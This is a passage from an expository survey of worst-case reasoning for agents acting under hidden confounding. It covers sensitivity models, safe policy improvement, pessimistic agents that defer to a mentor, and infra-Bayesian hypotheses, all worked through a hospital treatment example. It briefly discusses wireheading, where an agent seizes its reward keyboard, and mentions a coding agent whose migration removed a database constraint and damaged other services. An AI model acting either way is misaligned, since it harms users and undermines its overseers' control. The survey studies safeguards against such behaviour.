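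### Limiting the hidden influence

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, makes such an assumption. It limits how much a hidden factor can change the odds of treatment, which are the probability of being treated divided by the probability of not being treated. For patients with the same recorded characteristics, the true odds given the hidden factor must be between 1/Λ and Λ times the odds estimated from the records. The analyst chooses the sensitivity parameter Λ (some papers use Γ). Setting Λ to 1 assumes no hidden confounding, and letting it grow without limit gives Manski's bounds.

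In the hospital's records, the odds of treatment are 0.5/0.5 = 1. The true odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for mild cases and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for severe ones, so Λ must be at least 4 to account for severity.

To estimate what would happen if everyone received the treatment, an analyst weights each treated patient by 1 divided by that patient's probability of treatment. In the records this probability is 0.5, so every patient has a weight of 2. The correct weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a mild case and 1/0.2 = 5 for a severe one, but the agent cannot tell which patients are which. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give the limits that Λ implies. With a recorded weight of 2, the true weight lies between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ, which at Λ = 4 means between 1.25 and 5. The weights in each treatment group must also average 2, because each group is half of the patients and has to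 represent all of them.

The worst case for treating everyone gives the patients who recovered the smallest weight, 1.25. The others must then have a weight of (2 − 0.7 × 1.25)/0.3 = 3.75 to keep the average at 2. The other extremes follow in the same way:

| Policy and case, at Λ = 4 | Weight if recovered | Weight if not recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, worst | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.4375 |
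| Treat everyone, best | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 2.32 = 0.8125 |
| Treat no one, worst | 1.25 | 2.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.3125 |
| Treat no one, best | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.75 = 0.6875 |

The effect of treatment therefore lies between 0.4375 − 0.6875 = −0.25 and 0.8125 − 0.3125 = +0.50. Both bounds are sharp, meaning the true effect could equal either one given the records and Λ. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of Λ.

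| Λ | Range of the treatment effect | Worst case, treat everyone | Worst case, treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5/3 | 0 to +0.36 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.075 to +0.40 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| 4 | −0.25 to +0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | −0.40 to +0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The apparent benefit is guaranteed to keep its sign only while Λ is below 5/3. At Λ = 5/3, the weights can range from 1.6 to 2.67. The least favourable weights are 1.71 for treated patients who recovered, 2.67 for treated patients who did not, 2.4 for untreated patients who recovered and 1.6 for untreated patients who did not. Both policies then have a recovery rate of 0.60, so the effect is zero. Treating everyone also loses its guarantee of matching current practice at this value of Λ.

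A certificate can be wrong if Λ is set too low. If the hospital chose Λ = 1.5, the worst-case recovery rate from treating everyone would be 0.625, and the agent would certify an improvement of 0.025 even though the policy would lower the recovery rate by 0.05.

Treating no one is the best of the three policies, but the method does not certify it at any value of Λ. Raising Λ widens the range around the original estimate, which favours treatment. The method can therefore make an agent withdraw a wrong recommendation, but it cannot lead the agent to the best policy in this example.

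The model also places no limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects recovery. Its worst case for treating everyone at Λ = 4 is therefore 0.44, lower than the 0.54 from the bounding factor behind the E-value, which limits the hidden factor's links to both treatment and recovery.

### Improving on a baseline

Kallus and Zhou use these limits to choose policies that should do no worse than a baseline, an approach called *safe policy improvement*. The analyst first estimates each patient's probability of treatment from the records and sets a value for Λ. For any candidate policy, the algorithm finds the permitted weights that make it look worst compared with the baseline. It sorts the patients by how much they count against the candidate, and gives the highest weights to those above a cutoff and the lowest to the rest. Next it adjusts the policy to improve this worst case, finds the new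 worst weights and repeats.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy's true shortfall from the baseline is no larger than the calculated worst-case shortfall plus an error term that shrinks as the number of records grows. If the baseline is one of the candidates, the calculated worst-case shortfall cannot be above zero, because the algorithm could pick the baseline. If it is far enough below zero to outweigh the error term, the new policy is better than the baseline with the same high probability. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment, that the set of candidate policies is not too flexible, and that the true weights lie within the limits.

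Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect the heart until randomized trials showed otherwise. They learned policies from the Women's Health Initiative's observational study and evaluated them on data from its parallel randomized trial, simulating part of the data so that they could vary the treatment's effects. Policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while the robust ones could improve on the baseline.

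The guarantee depends on the baseline. Kallus and Zhou require the baseline to be a rule based on recorded characteristics, such as treating no one, which rules out the existing practice of clinicians who respond to something unrecorded. In Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example, a policy guaranteed to do better than giving nobody the drug (40% survival) could still do worse than the doctors' existing practice (44%).

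The original method is also more cautious than its assumptions require. It lets the weights take any values within the limits and then rescales them to the correct average, which can push them outside the limits. In the hospital at Λ = 4, the worst weights for treated patients are 1.25 and 5, which average 2.375 instead of 2. After rescaling, treating everyone has a worst case of 0.37 and treating no one has a best case of 0.80. The difference of −0.43 is lower than −0.40, the lowest effect the records allow without any assumptions. With this formula, the apparent benefit keeps its sign only up to Λ = 1.53, not 1.67.

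*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search for the worst weights with a formula for the sharp bound. It estimates the bound with the lowest variance any unbiased method can achieve, and allows more than two treatments. The method still requires every kind of patient to have had some chance of each treatment, and its guarantee fails if the analyst sets the sensitivity parameter too low.

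Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, also derive sharp bounds, and compare two ways of acting on them. One is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case outcome. The other is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case improvement over a baseline, which means departing from the baseline only when the whole range of effects favours the change. They contrast the second with a more permissive rule by Pu and Zhang, which treats patients if the upper end of the effect's range is further from zero than the lower end. These rules lead to different decisions in the hospital, even though they all use the same range:

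| Rule, at Λ = 4 | Comparison | Choice | True recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case recovery, treating everyone or no one | 0.44 against 0.31 | Treat everyone | 0.55 |
| Pu and Zhang's rule | +0.50 against −0.25 | Treat everyone | 0.55 |
| Improve on treating no one | Effect could be −0.25 | Treat no one | 0.65 |
| Improve on current practice | 0.44 against 0.60 | Keep current practice | 0.60 |

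The first rule selects the harmful policy because it compares only the lower ends of the two ranges. This leaves out the possibility that produces the effect of −0.25, in which treating everyone could give a recovery rate of 0.44 while treating no one gives 0.69. The third rule selects the best policy only because the hospital used it as the baseline. If the baseline were treating everyone, the rule would keep that policy instead.

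Jin and colleagues applied their methods to two programmes in the United States. In a job-training study, a standard method that ignores hidden confounding recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for more confounding, their method became more selective, favouring people with more education and lower past earnings. For Head Start, which offers early education to poor children, the standard method recommended enrolling no one, while theirs prioritized children from families with lower incomes and less-educated mothers.

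The Head Start result presumably comes from the rule that compares worst-case outcomes. The rule that requires an improvement over no enrolment could not have added children, because allowing for confounding only lowers the lower bound on the effect. Both applications show that allowing for confounding changes the recommendation, but not that people would be better off under the new one.

### Adding trials that left something out

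Trials can lift the ceiling on what an agent can certify, even if they did not record everything the new policy would use. Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, consider a policy based on two sets of patient characteristics, C1 and C2. The observational records contain both, but a hidden confounder affects them. One trial recorded only C1 and another only C2. Joshi and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes

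(lowest average outcome in any model consistent with all the data) − (current average outcome)

The second term comes straight from the records, so it includes the benefit of anything the clinicians noticed but did not write down.

The main example has two treatment options, 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the share of people who belong to a particular group (C1 = 0 and C2 = 1) and would do well under option 0. The true share is 0.81, because the group makes up 81% of the population and everyone in it would do well under that option. The observational records alone guarantee only that the share is at least 0.405, because only half the group received option 0.

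The trial that recorded C1 shows that 0.81 of the population have C1 = 0 and do well under option 0, but not how many of them have C2 = 1. The records limit how many can have C2 = 0. Among people with C1 = 0 and C2 = 0, those who received option 0 all did badly, so they cannot be part of the 0.81. Those who received option 1 make up 0.045 of the population, and all of them might have done well under option 0. So at least 0.81 − 0.045 = 0.765 of the population have C1 = 0 and C2 = 1 and do well under option 0.

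Using both trials and the records raises the guarantee to 0.805. The trial that recorded C2 shows that at most 0.01 of the population have C2 = 0 and do well under option 0. In the records, half of those people do not have C1 = 0, so at most 0.005 must be subtracted from 0.81. Joshi and colleagues prove that their combined bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions.

The current average outcome in this example is 0.50. From the records alone, the highest average outcome any policy can guarantee is also exactly 0.50, as the earlier inequality requires. Once the first trial is available, giving option 0 to this one group guarantees at least 0.765, so the agent can certify a large improvement. This gain comes from combining the trial with the records, because a trial that recorded only C1 would guarantee nothing for the group by itself.

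Joshi and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy with the best worst case, even if it doesn't beat the baseline, so the user has to compare the two. Without trial data, the algorithm would recommend treating everyone in the hospital, because a worst case of 0.35 is better than one of 0.25. But 0.35 is still 0.25 below current practice, so the safe response would be to change nothing.

### An observed improvement is not a certificate

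Joshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on the International Stroke Trial, which studied aspirin among other treatments. They created an artificial observational data set by selecting patients from the trial according to age, sex, blood pressure and whether the patient was conscious. They then hid the consciousness variable from the algorithm and measured six-month survival in the held-out 30% of the data.

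The learned policies did better than the policy that generated the artificial records. The choice of bounds made little difference, and Joshi and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect was small and confined to a narrow range of blood pressure. They also warn that their simplified statistical model of the patients' characteristics could have biased the bounds.

This is evidence that the policies worked on one problem, but it doesn't show that the algorithm could have guaranteed this in advance. The published results give the average survival under each policy, but not the policy's worst-case survival minus the baseline. One of the successful policies used only the bound from observational records, which cannot certify any policy. Similarly, treating no one in the hospital would raise recovery from 0.60 to 0.65, but an agent with only the records could not guarantee more than 0.25.

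An agent can calculate a certificate before anyone tries the policy, but the certificate holds only if its assumptions do. An agent that waits for one may also keep a worse practice indefinitely.

### Faster calculations and wider uses

Bounds used to require a separate derivation or a slow calculation for each new problem. *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding* (Bellot and Chiappa, 2024) gives tighter bounds on the effects of policies when the analyst can supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Its estimates also work with many variables and with continuous data.

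Bellot's 2026 paper gives a test, based on the causal graph, for whether a single linear program will find the sharp bounds. The test requires variables with a limited number of values, a correct graph, and no more than two hidden causes in any connected group of confounded variables. Linear programs are much easier to solve than the general problem, whose size grows exponentially. The limits that Λ imposes are also linear, so adding them keeps this advantage. In one example, setting Λ to 3 narrowed the range from 0.215–0.468 to 0.251–0.370. Bellot has released a software package, partialid, that combines the data with the user's chosen assumptions.

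Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained a neural network on simulated causal models to estimate bounds directly from a data set. With 400 records, the network took about 25 milliseconds, compared with about 1,500 for an earlier sampling method, and its bounds were equally wide on average. An agent could use a method this fast every time it considers an action. However, the bounds are guaranteed to contain every possible effect only as the data set grows without limit, and the experiments covered only systems of two yes-or-no variables.

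*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) studies treatments that vary continuously, such as doses. It describes two systems that generate identical records, although a dose of zero is best in one and worst in the other. Zhang assumes that similar doses have similar effects, and that a hidden factor does not make one dose much more likely than a similar one. These assumptions give sharp bounds even for doses that nobody in the records received. The outcome must have known upper and lower limits, and the analyst has to specify two constants for how quickly effects and dosing can change. These constants play the same role as Λ and cannot be determined from the data.

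Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, try to avoid sensitivity parameters. They prove that the probability of treatment alone limits how far the distribution of outcomes under an intervention can differ from the distribution in the records. For instance, if 90% of patients already receive a treatment, giving it to everyone can change the overall distribution of outcomes only by a limited amount. They use five measures of the distance between distributions to turn this limit into a range for the average outcome.

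The paper presents the method as suitable for outcomes with no upper or lower limit, but its formulas give an infinite upper bound when the outcome has no upper limit. This is unavoidable without a further assumption. If half the patients never received a treatment and their results under it could be arbitrarily good, so could the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, Manski's older method gives tighter bounds. For the hospital, it puts the recovery rate from treating everyone between 0.35 and 0.85, while the best of the five measures gives 0.26 to 0.94. Because the newer method uses only observational records, it cannot guarantee that any policy would do better than the hospital's current recovery rate of 0.60.

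## Learning agents that plan for the worst model they cannot rule out

Partial identification estimates a range of possible effects from a fixed dataset. An agent that acts repeatedly can also learn from the results of its actions. Each result changes how plausible its models are, and the agent can plan for the worst model that is still plausible.

Two designs from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, plan for the worst model they cannot rule out. A *pessimistic agent* has complete models of the world and ignores the least probable ones. An *infra-Bayesian agent* has hypotheses that may describe only part of the world, and it assumes the worst about the rest.

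### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that takes an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its world-models gives the probability of every observation and reward. These probabilities may depend on the whole history, so the agent does not assume that the same situation ever recurs. It starts with a prior weight on each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

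The value of following a policy π from time t, if model ν is correct, is

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × expected value of (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ (at least 0 and less than 1) sets how much later rewards count. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average this value over all its models. The pessimistic agent instead collects models in order of weight, most probable first, until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses

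the policy π that maximizes [ min over ν in the set of V(π, ν) ]

Suppose the hospital's agent has three models, one with no confounding, one with half-strength confounding and one with full-strength confounding. It gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Once a year it chooses whether to treat everyone, no one or every second patient, and it looks only one year ahead (γ = 0). Treating every second patient gives a recovery rate of 0.60 in all three models.

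| β | Confounding in the models considered | Worst case, treat everyone | Worst case, treat every second patient | Worst case, treat no one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Treat everyone |
| 0.80 | None, half | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Treat everyone |
| 0.95 | None, half, full | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Treat every second patient |

The choice changes when β reaches 0.9, because the set then includes the full-strength model. An agent that averaged over the models would treat everyone, expecting a recovery rate of 0.66.

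Confounding in the hospital is in fact at full strength. With 1,000 patients a year, the agent with β = 0.95 should see about 600 recoveries in its first year, and the other two agents should see about 550. A total of 550 is evidence for the full-strength model, because the other two models predict 700 and 625. A total of 600 fits all three models, but the agent with β = 0.95 can also compare the patients it treated with those it did not. About 55% of the treated and 65% of the untreated would recover, which only the full-strength model predicts. All three agents would therefore probably treat no one from the second year on. Pessimism leads to about 50 more recoveries here, but it would matter much more if the first year's mistake were irreversible. No value of β would help an agent whose models all assumed no confounding, because the records would leave it only with models that favour treatment.

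### When the agent asks a mentor

Pessimism discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent can ask the mentor to choose its next action. It also keeps a weighted set of models of how the mentor behaves.

At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights. It calculates X, the value of the mentor's policy in that world, and compares it with Y, its own worst-case value. It defers to the mentor if

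X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a new random positive number each time, for example one drawn evenly from between 0 and 2. Suppose the agent with β = 0.95 is sure that its mentor would treat everyone. Its own worst-case value is 0.60. If it draws the model without confounding, X is 0.70, and Z is small enough 5% of the time. If it draws the half-strength model, X is 0.625 and the chance is 1.25%. With the full-strength model, X is 0.55 and the agent does not ask. Its overall chance of asking is 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 1.25%, or about 3.4%.

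Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the chance of asking falls towards zero. Roughly, if some model with lasting weight implied that the mentor could do much better, the agent would keep asking until it either learned to do as well or found evidence against that model.

The agent can do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

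These results hold in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that total losses cannot be bounded in general environments because some contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from.

The hospital's clinicians would not qualify as a mentor either. The proofs assume that an action's results depend on the recorded history and the action, not on who chose it. But 70% of treated patients recover when clinicians choose whom to treat, while 55% recover when the agent treats everyone. No world-model of the permitted kind fits both recovery rates unless the agent can see how ill each patient is. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee for safe policy improvement has a similar restriction.

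### Avoiding events that have never happened

The main safety result concerns an event E that the agent has never seen, such as the first removal of a constraint from a shared database. A program with limited time and memory must be able to tell from the history and the agent's chosen action whether E has happened.

Cohen and Hutter imagine a second model, μ_E, that matches the true environment, μ, until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The two models make identical predictions before E happens, so no evidence up to that point can change their relative weights. The models that the agent ignores have a total weight below 1 − β, so if μ_E alone weighs more than 1 − β, the agent must be considering it. Then any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses another policy. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks the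 mentor.

The remaining risk is that misleading evidence could temporarily push the weights of μ and μ_E too low. Cohen and Hutter bound this risk and obtain

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. If the mentor would not cause E either, then E will probably never happen.

The guarantee requires β to be extremely close to 1 when μ_E has little weight. If w(μ_E) is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%. With β at 0.99, the formula gives −9, which guarantees nothing. Designers cannot calculate w(μ_E) without knowing the true environment, but they can increase it by first letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while.

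The theorem is useful because nobody has to define the bad event or recognize it when it happens. Madapathi's coding agent had no variable for the damage its migration would cause to other services. Even without that variable, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid removing a constraint because it had never removed one before.

The same reasoning would stop the agent from being the first to try a useful innovation. Every action is also new in some respect, even if only in its date. For a given β, the agent avoids a kind of novelty only if the models that predict zero reward from it have enough weight to enter the set. Designers would want a β that rules out catastrophes without ruling out most harmless novelties, but the theorem does not show that one exists.

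Cohen and Hutter also discuss *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. Suppose a person types in the reward. Two models may fit the agent's data so far, one in which the reward is whatever number someone types and another in which it is how satisfied the person is. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considered both models would expect little reward from this, because the person would presumably be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and warn against treating it as settled.

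All the theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's mentor-models, and that real rewards always stay above some positive level even though the agent considers zero possible. Cohen and Hutter point out that a class containing every computable environment would make the first assumption harmless. But no computer could run such an agent, and they say their design is tractable only with a very simple model class. A simple class may omit the true environment, and the safety proof then fails at its first step, because μ_E is a modified copy of μ.

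### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism was a response to this problem. Its founding text, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), is by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who wrote as Diffractor. It considers a sequence of bits that is too complicated for the agent to predict in full, but in which every other bit is 0. The agent has no correct model of the whole sequence, but it can still learn this pattern and use it.

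An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real process belongs to the set. For the bit sequence, the set contains all distributions in which every other bit is 0, regardless of the remaining bits. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a hypothesis can be true even if the agent has no true complete model.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives another reason for wanting such hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so if Bob uses one, Alice's assumption about him is false. Giving both players more computing power does not solve this.

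The value of an action under a hypothesis is its *lower expectation*, the lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with another version of Ellsberg's urns. If a bet pays $100 when a ball is red, and the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet's lower expectation is $40. The same bet on black also has a lower expectation of $40.

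The sets are convex, so they include every weighted average of their members. This does not affect the worst case, since an average of members is never worse than the worst of them. Kosoy stresses that the opponent who seems to choose the worst distribution is a mathematical way to represent aversion to Knightian uncertainty, not a real adversary.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month to control symptoms A, B and C. Research has established how the medicines affect A, except for one number that varies between patients. It has also established how likely C is for each of the four combinations of A and B being present or absent, except for one unknown number per combination. Nobody understands B, which may depend on the patient's history in complicated ways. A hypothesis specifies the five numbers and places no constraint on B. The doctor can learn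 the numbers and choose medicines that work acceptably however B varies.

The hospital could have a similar problem if outbreaks changed the mix of mild and severe cases unpredictably. No model with a fixed recovery rate would then be right, but every patient's chance of recovery would still be at least 0.30 with treatment and at least 0.40 without. Treating no one has the better guarantee under this hypothesis, and it is also the right policy.

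### Two ways to combine models

Suppose an agent is unsure which of two models is right. A *weighted mixture* gives each a probability and averages their forecasts, while a *Knightian mixture* puts both in a set without weights and uses the lower forecast. Infra-Bayesian agents can use both methods, weighting the hypotheses and taking the worst case within each one.

The next table applies this to the hospital's three models. In the middle column, the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis of no confounding and 0.4 to the hypothesis that confounding is between half and full strength.

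| Policy | Weights on all three models | Weights between hypotheses, worst case within | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.66 | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Treat every second patient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Treat no one | 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.53 | 0.50 |

The infra-Bayesian agent in the middle column is less cautious than one that considers only the worst of the three models. It would switch to treating every second patient if its weight on confounding rose above two-thirds.

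This structure partly answers the common worry that an agent that always assumes the worst would never do anything. The agent can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on some danger, and then no longer has to plan for anything beyond it. It remains pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open.

### Why the agent must remember what did not happen

Updating a set of models is harder than updating a single one. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each model separately, makes an agent abandon a good plan.

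An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side showing and 0 otherwise. In another, called REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

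If the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Now suppose the coin shows heads:

| Answer and what the agent counts | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", counting only this branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", counting only this branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", counting both branches | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
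| "Tails", counting both branches | 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 |

An agent that forgets the tails branch is indifferent between the two answers. But before the toss, it would have preferred to plan on saying "tails" in both cases, since that guarantees 0.50 instead of 0.25. To keep to that plan, the agent must remember that the tails branch would have earned it an expected 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

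An ordinary Bayesian agent can ignore branches that did not happen, because their value adds the same constant to every answer's average and so cannot change which answer is best. But the constant differs between environments, so it can affect which environment is worst. An infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst case, therefore stores two things for each member of its set: a measure of what can still happen, scaled by how probable the observation was, and the value carried over from branches that the observation ruled out.

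This memory can make an agent's updates extremely sensitive to outliers. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* shows this in a worked example where the agent cares a lot about events that its past observations make unlikely. The theory is also hard to learn, and the founders now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their original posts.

### How quickly an agent can learn

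Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that makes T decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and nature picks any distribution of results that the true hypothesis allows for that action. Nature may respond to everything that has happened so far. If f(a) is the lowest expected reward that the hypothesis allows for action a, then

regret = T × (highest f(a) of any action) − expected total reward

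where nature behaves in the way that makes this largest. The agent's regret is therefore its shortfall from what it could have guaranteed if it had known the hypothesis from the start.

This is a weaker standard than comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because an earlier result showed that, in some problems with several steps per episode, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

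The weaker standard also allows poor decisions. Suppose half the hospital's patients are severe cases on average, but outbreaks make the timing unpredictable. Suppose also that the agent's strongest true hypothesis is the one that guarantees 0.30 with treatment and 0.40 without. An agent that treated everyone would average 0.55 and have no regret, even though treating no one would average 0.65. When several hypotheses are true, the agent has to do about as well as the best guarantee among them, so adding a stronger true hypothesis improves the result.

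Appel and Kosoy's algorithm forecasts the results of each action by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. The forecasts must therefore come close to satisfying every true hypothesis.

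One extra bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. Without it, the market's forecasts could be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be wrong. For example, if an action always earns 0.8 and the hypothesis guarantees only that it earns at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 would be consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

For a finite class of hypotheses, the bound on total forecasting error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 10.6 for 1,000 hypotheses and 17.5 for a million. An agent can therefore consider many partial descriptions without needing much more data, though it may need far more computing time.

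Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to tasks with repeated episodes and a limited number of states and actions. Their bound on regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with its two-thirds power. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound, compared with 1,000 under the old one. They also improve the bound for a simpler kind of bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly and sees only the result of the option it picks. In this problem, called *robust linear bandits* and taken from Kosoy's thesis, linear equations limit what nature can do. The new bound grows with the number of dimensions, while the earlier one grew with its square. They don't address how long the calculations would take.

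### Which problems a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak addressed computing time in October 2026 with an algorithm for a type of robust linear bandit. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. They had first proved a weaker bound, with regret growing as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it using their notes.

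The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has learned are possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It repeats the action with the best score until the average result falls too far outside the ellipsoid, then expands the ellipsoid to include that result and chooses again. The number of expansions grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the true hypothesis allows some outcomes that never occur, the agent never learns that they are possible, and its performance doesn't suffer.

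The method requires the possible actions to form a ball, the possible outcomes to form another ball, and the reward and constraints to be linear. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means experts believe no efficient algorithm exists for it. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all the ways to assign probabilities to a list of results. A simplex is the natural shape for the eight combinations of Kosoy's three symptoms. The problem would still be manageable with eight combinations, but a much longer list could make it too slow to solve. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the actions form a general shape with flat sides, or if the constraints multiply three unknowns together instead of two.

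In all these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which an agent that knows the hypothesis can easily find the best action, but learning the hypothesis is still hard. Better planning algorithms alone would therefore not make infra-Bayesian learning practical.

### What the agent still has to get right

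Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption of realizability but still requires the real world to satisfy some hypothesis in the class. A designer can always meet this requirement by including a hypothesis that allows anything, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing useful. A useful guarantee requires the class to contain a hypothesis that is both true and informative. Appel and Kosoy argue that partial descriptions may be much easier to specify and learn than complete ones. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but not what people will do. Their claim is plausible where people already know which parts of a problem are regular. It is less clear for a hidden influence that nobody suspects, because a designer who is unaware of it could write a hypothesis that is too strong.

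Worst-case decisions also depend on where the designer draws the boundaries of a set, just as the results of robust decision making depend on the range of futures. In the hospital example, treating everyone has the best worst case if the hypothesis covers confounding up to 60% of full strength. Treating every second patient is best if the hypothesis covers everything from zero to full strength, and treating no one is best, with a worst case of 0.605, if it covers only 70% to full strength.

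The pessimistic agent has a similar problem, because the set of models it considers depends on how finely the designer divides them. With β = 0.5, the hospital's agent considered only the model without confounding, which had a weight of 0.6. If the designer had instead entered 60 almost identical versions of that model, each with a weight of 0.01, the agent's beliefs would have been in substance the same. But the half-strength and full-strength models would have ranked first, and the agent would have treated every second patient.

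Proponents of both designs can reply that learning reduces these effects. As results come in, wrong models lose weight and false hypotheses fail, so the initial choice of set matters less. This is an advantage over a single analysis of old records only if the agent's actions produce the evidence it needs and its early mistakes are not permanent.

The two designs offer different protection against permanent mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's agent can operate in a world with traps, and the theorem on unprecedented events gives some assurance that it will avoid them, but its class of models must contain a complete and correct model of that world. Appel and Kosoy's agent needs only a true partial description, but its regret bounds assume that each action's guarantee is the same in every round, whatever the agent did before. If treating everyone for a year made the illness permanently resistant to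 treatment, that assumption could fail, and the bounds would then no longer apply.

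## Agents that expect to be surprised

An agent that plans for the worst of its hypotheses is still unprepared for an event that none of them allows. Some economists and philosophers therefore study agents that know their list of possibilities is incomplete. Such an agent adds to the list when it discovers something new. Until then, it can assign a probability and a value to encountering something it has not thought of, and still choose the action with the highest expected value.

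### When a new possibility appears

When evidence rules out one hypothesis without favouring any of the others, Bayes' rule raises the probabilities of the others but keeps their ratios the same. For example, two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 both become more probable when a third is eliminated, but their ratio stays at four to one. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), applies the same idea to an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent makes room for it by lowering the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so their ratios do not change.

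For example, the hospital's agent might have two explanations for why treated patients recover more often: the treatment works (0.8), or the records contain errors (0.2). A nurse then points out that clinicians mostly treat mild cases. If the agent gives this explanation a probability of 0.5, the other two fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The rule does not determine the new explanation's probability, and 0.05 or 0.95 would satisfy it equally well. Karni and Vierø accept that their theory does not predict the probability of a new event, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine an agent's prior either.

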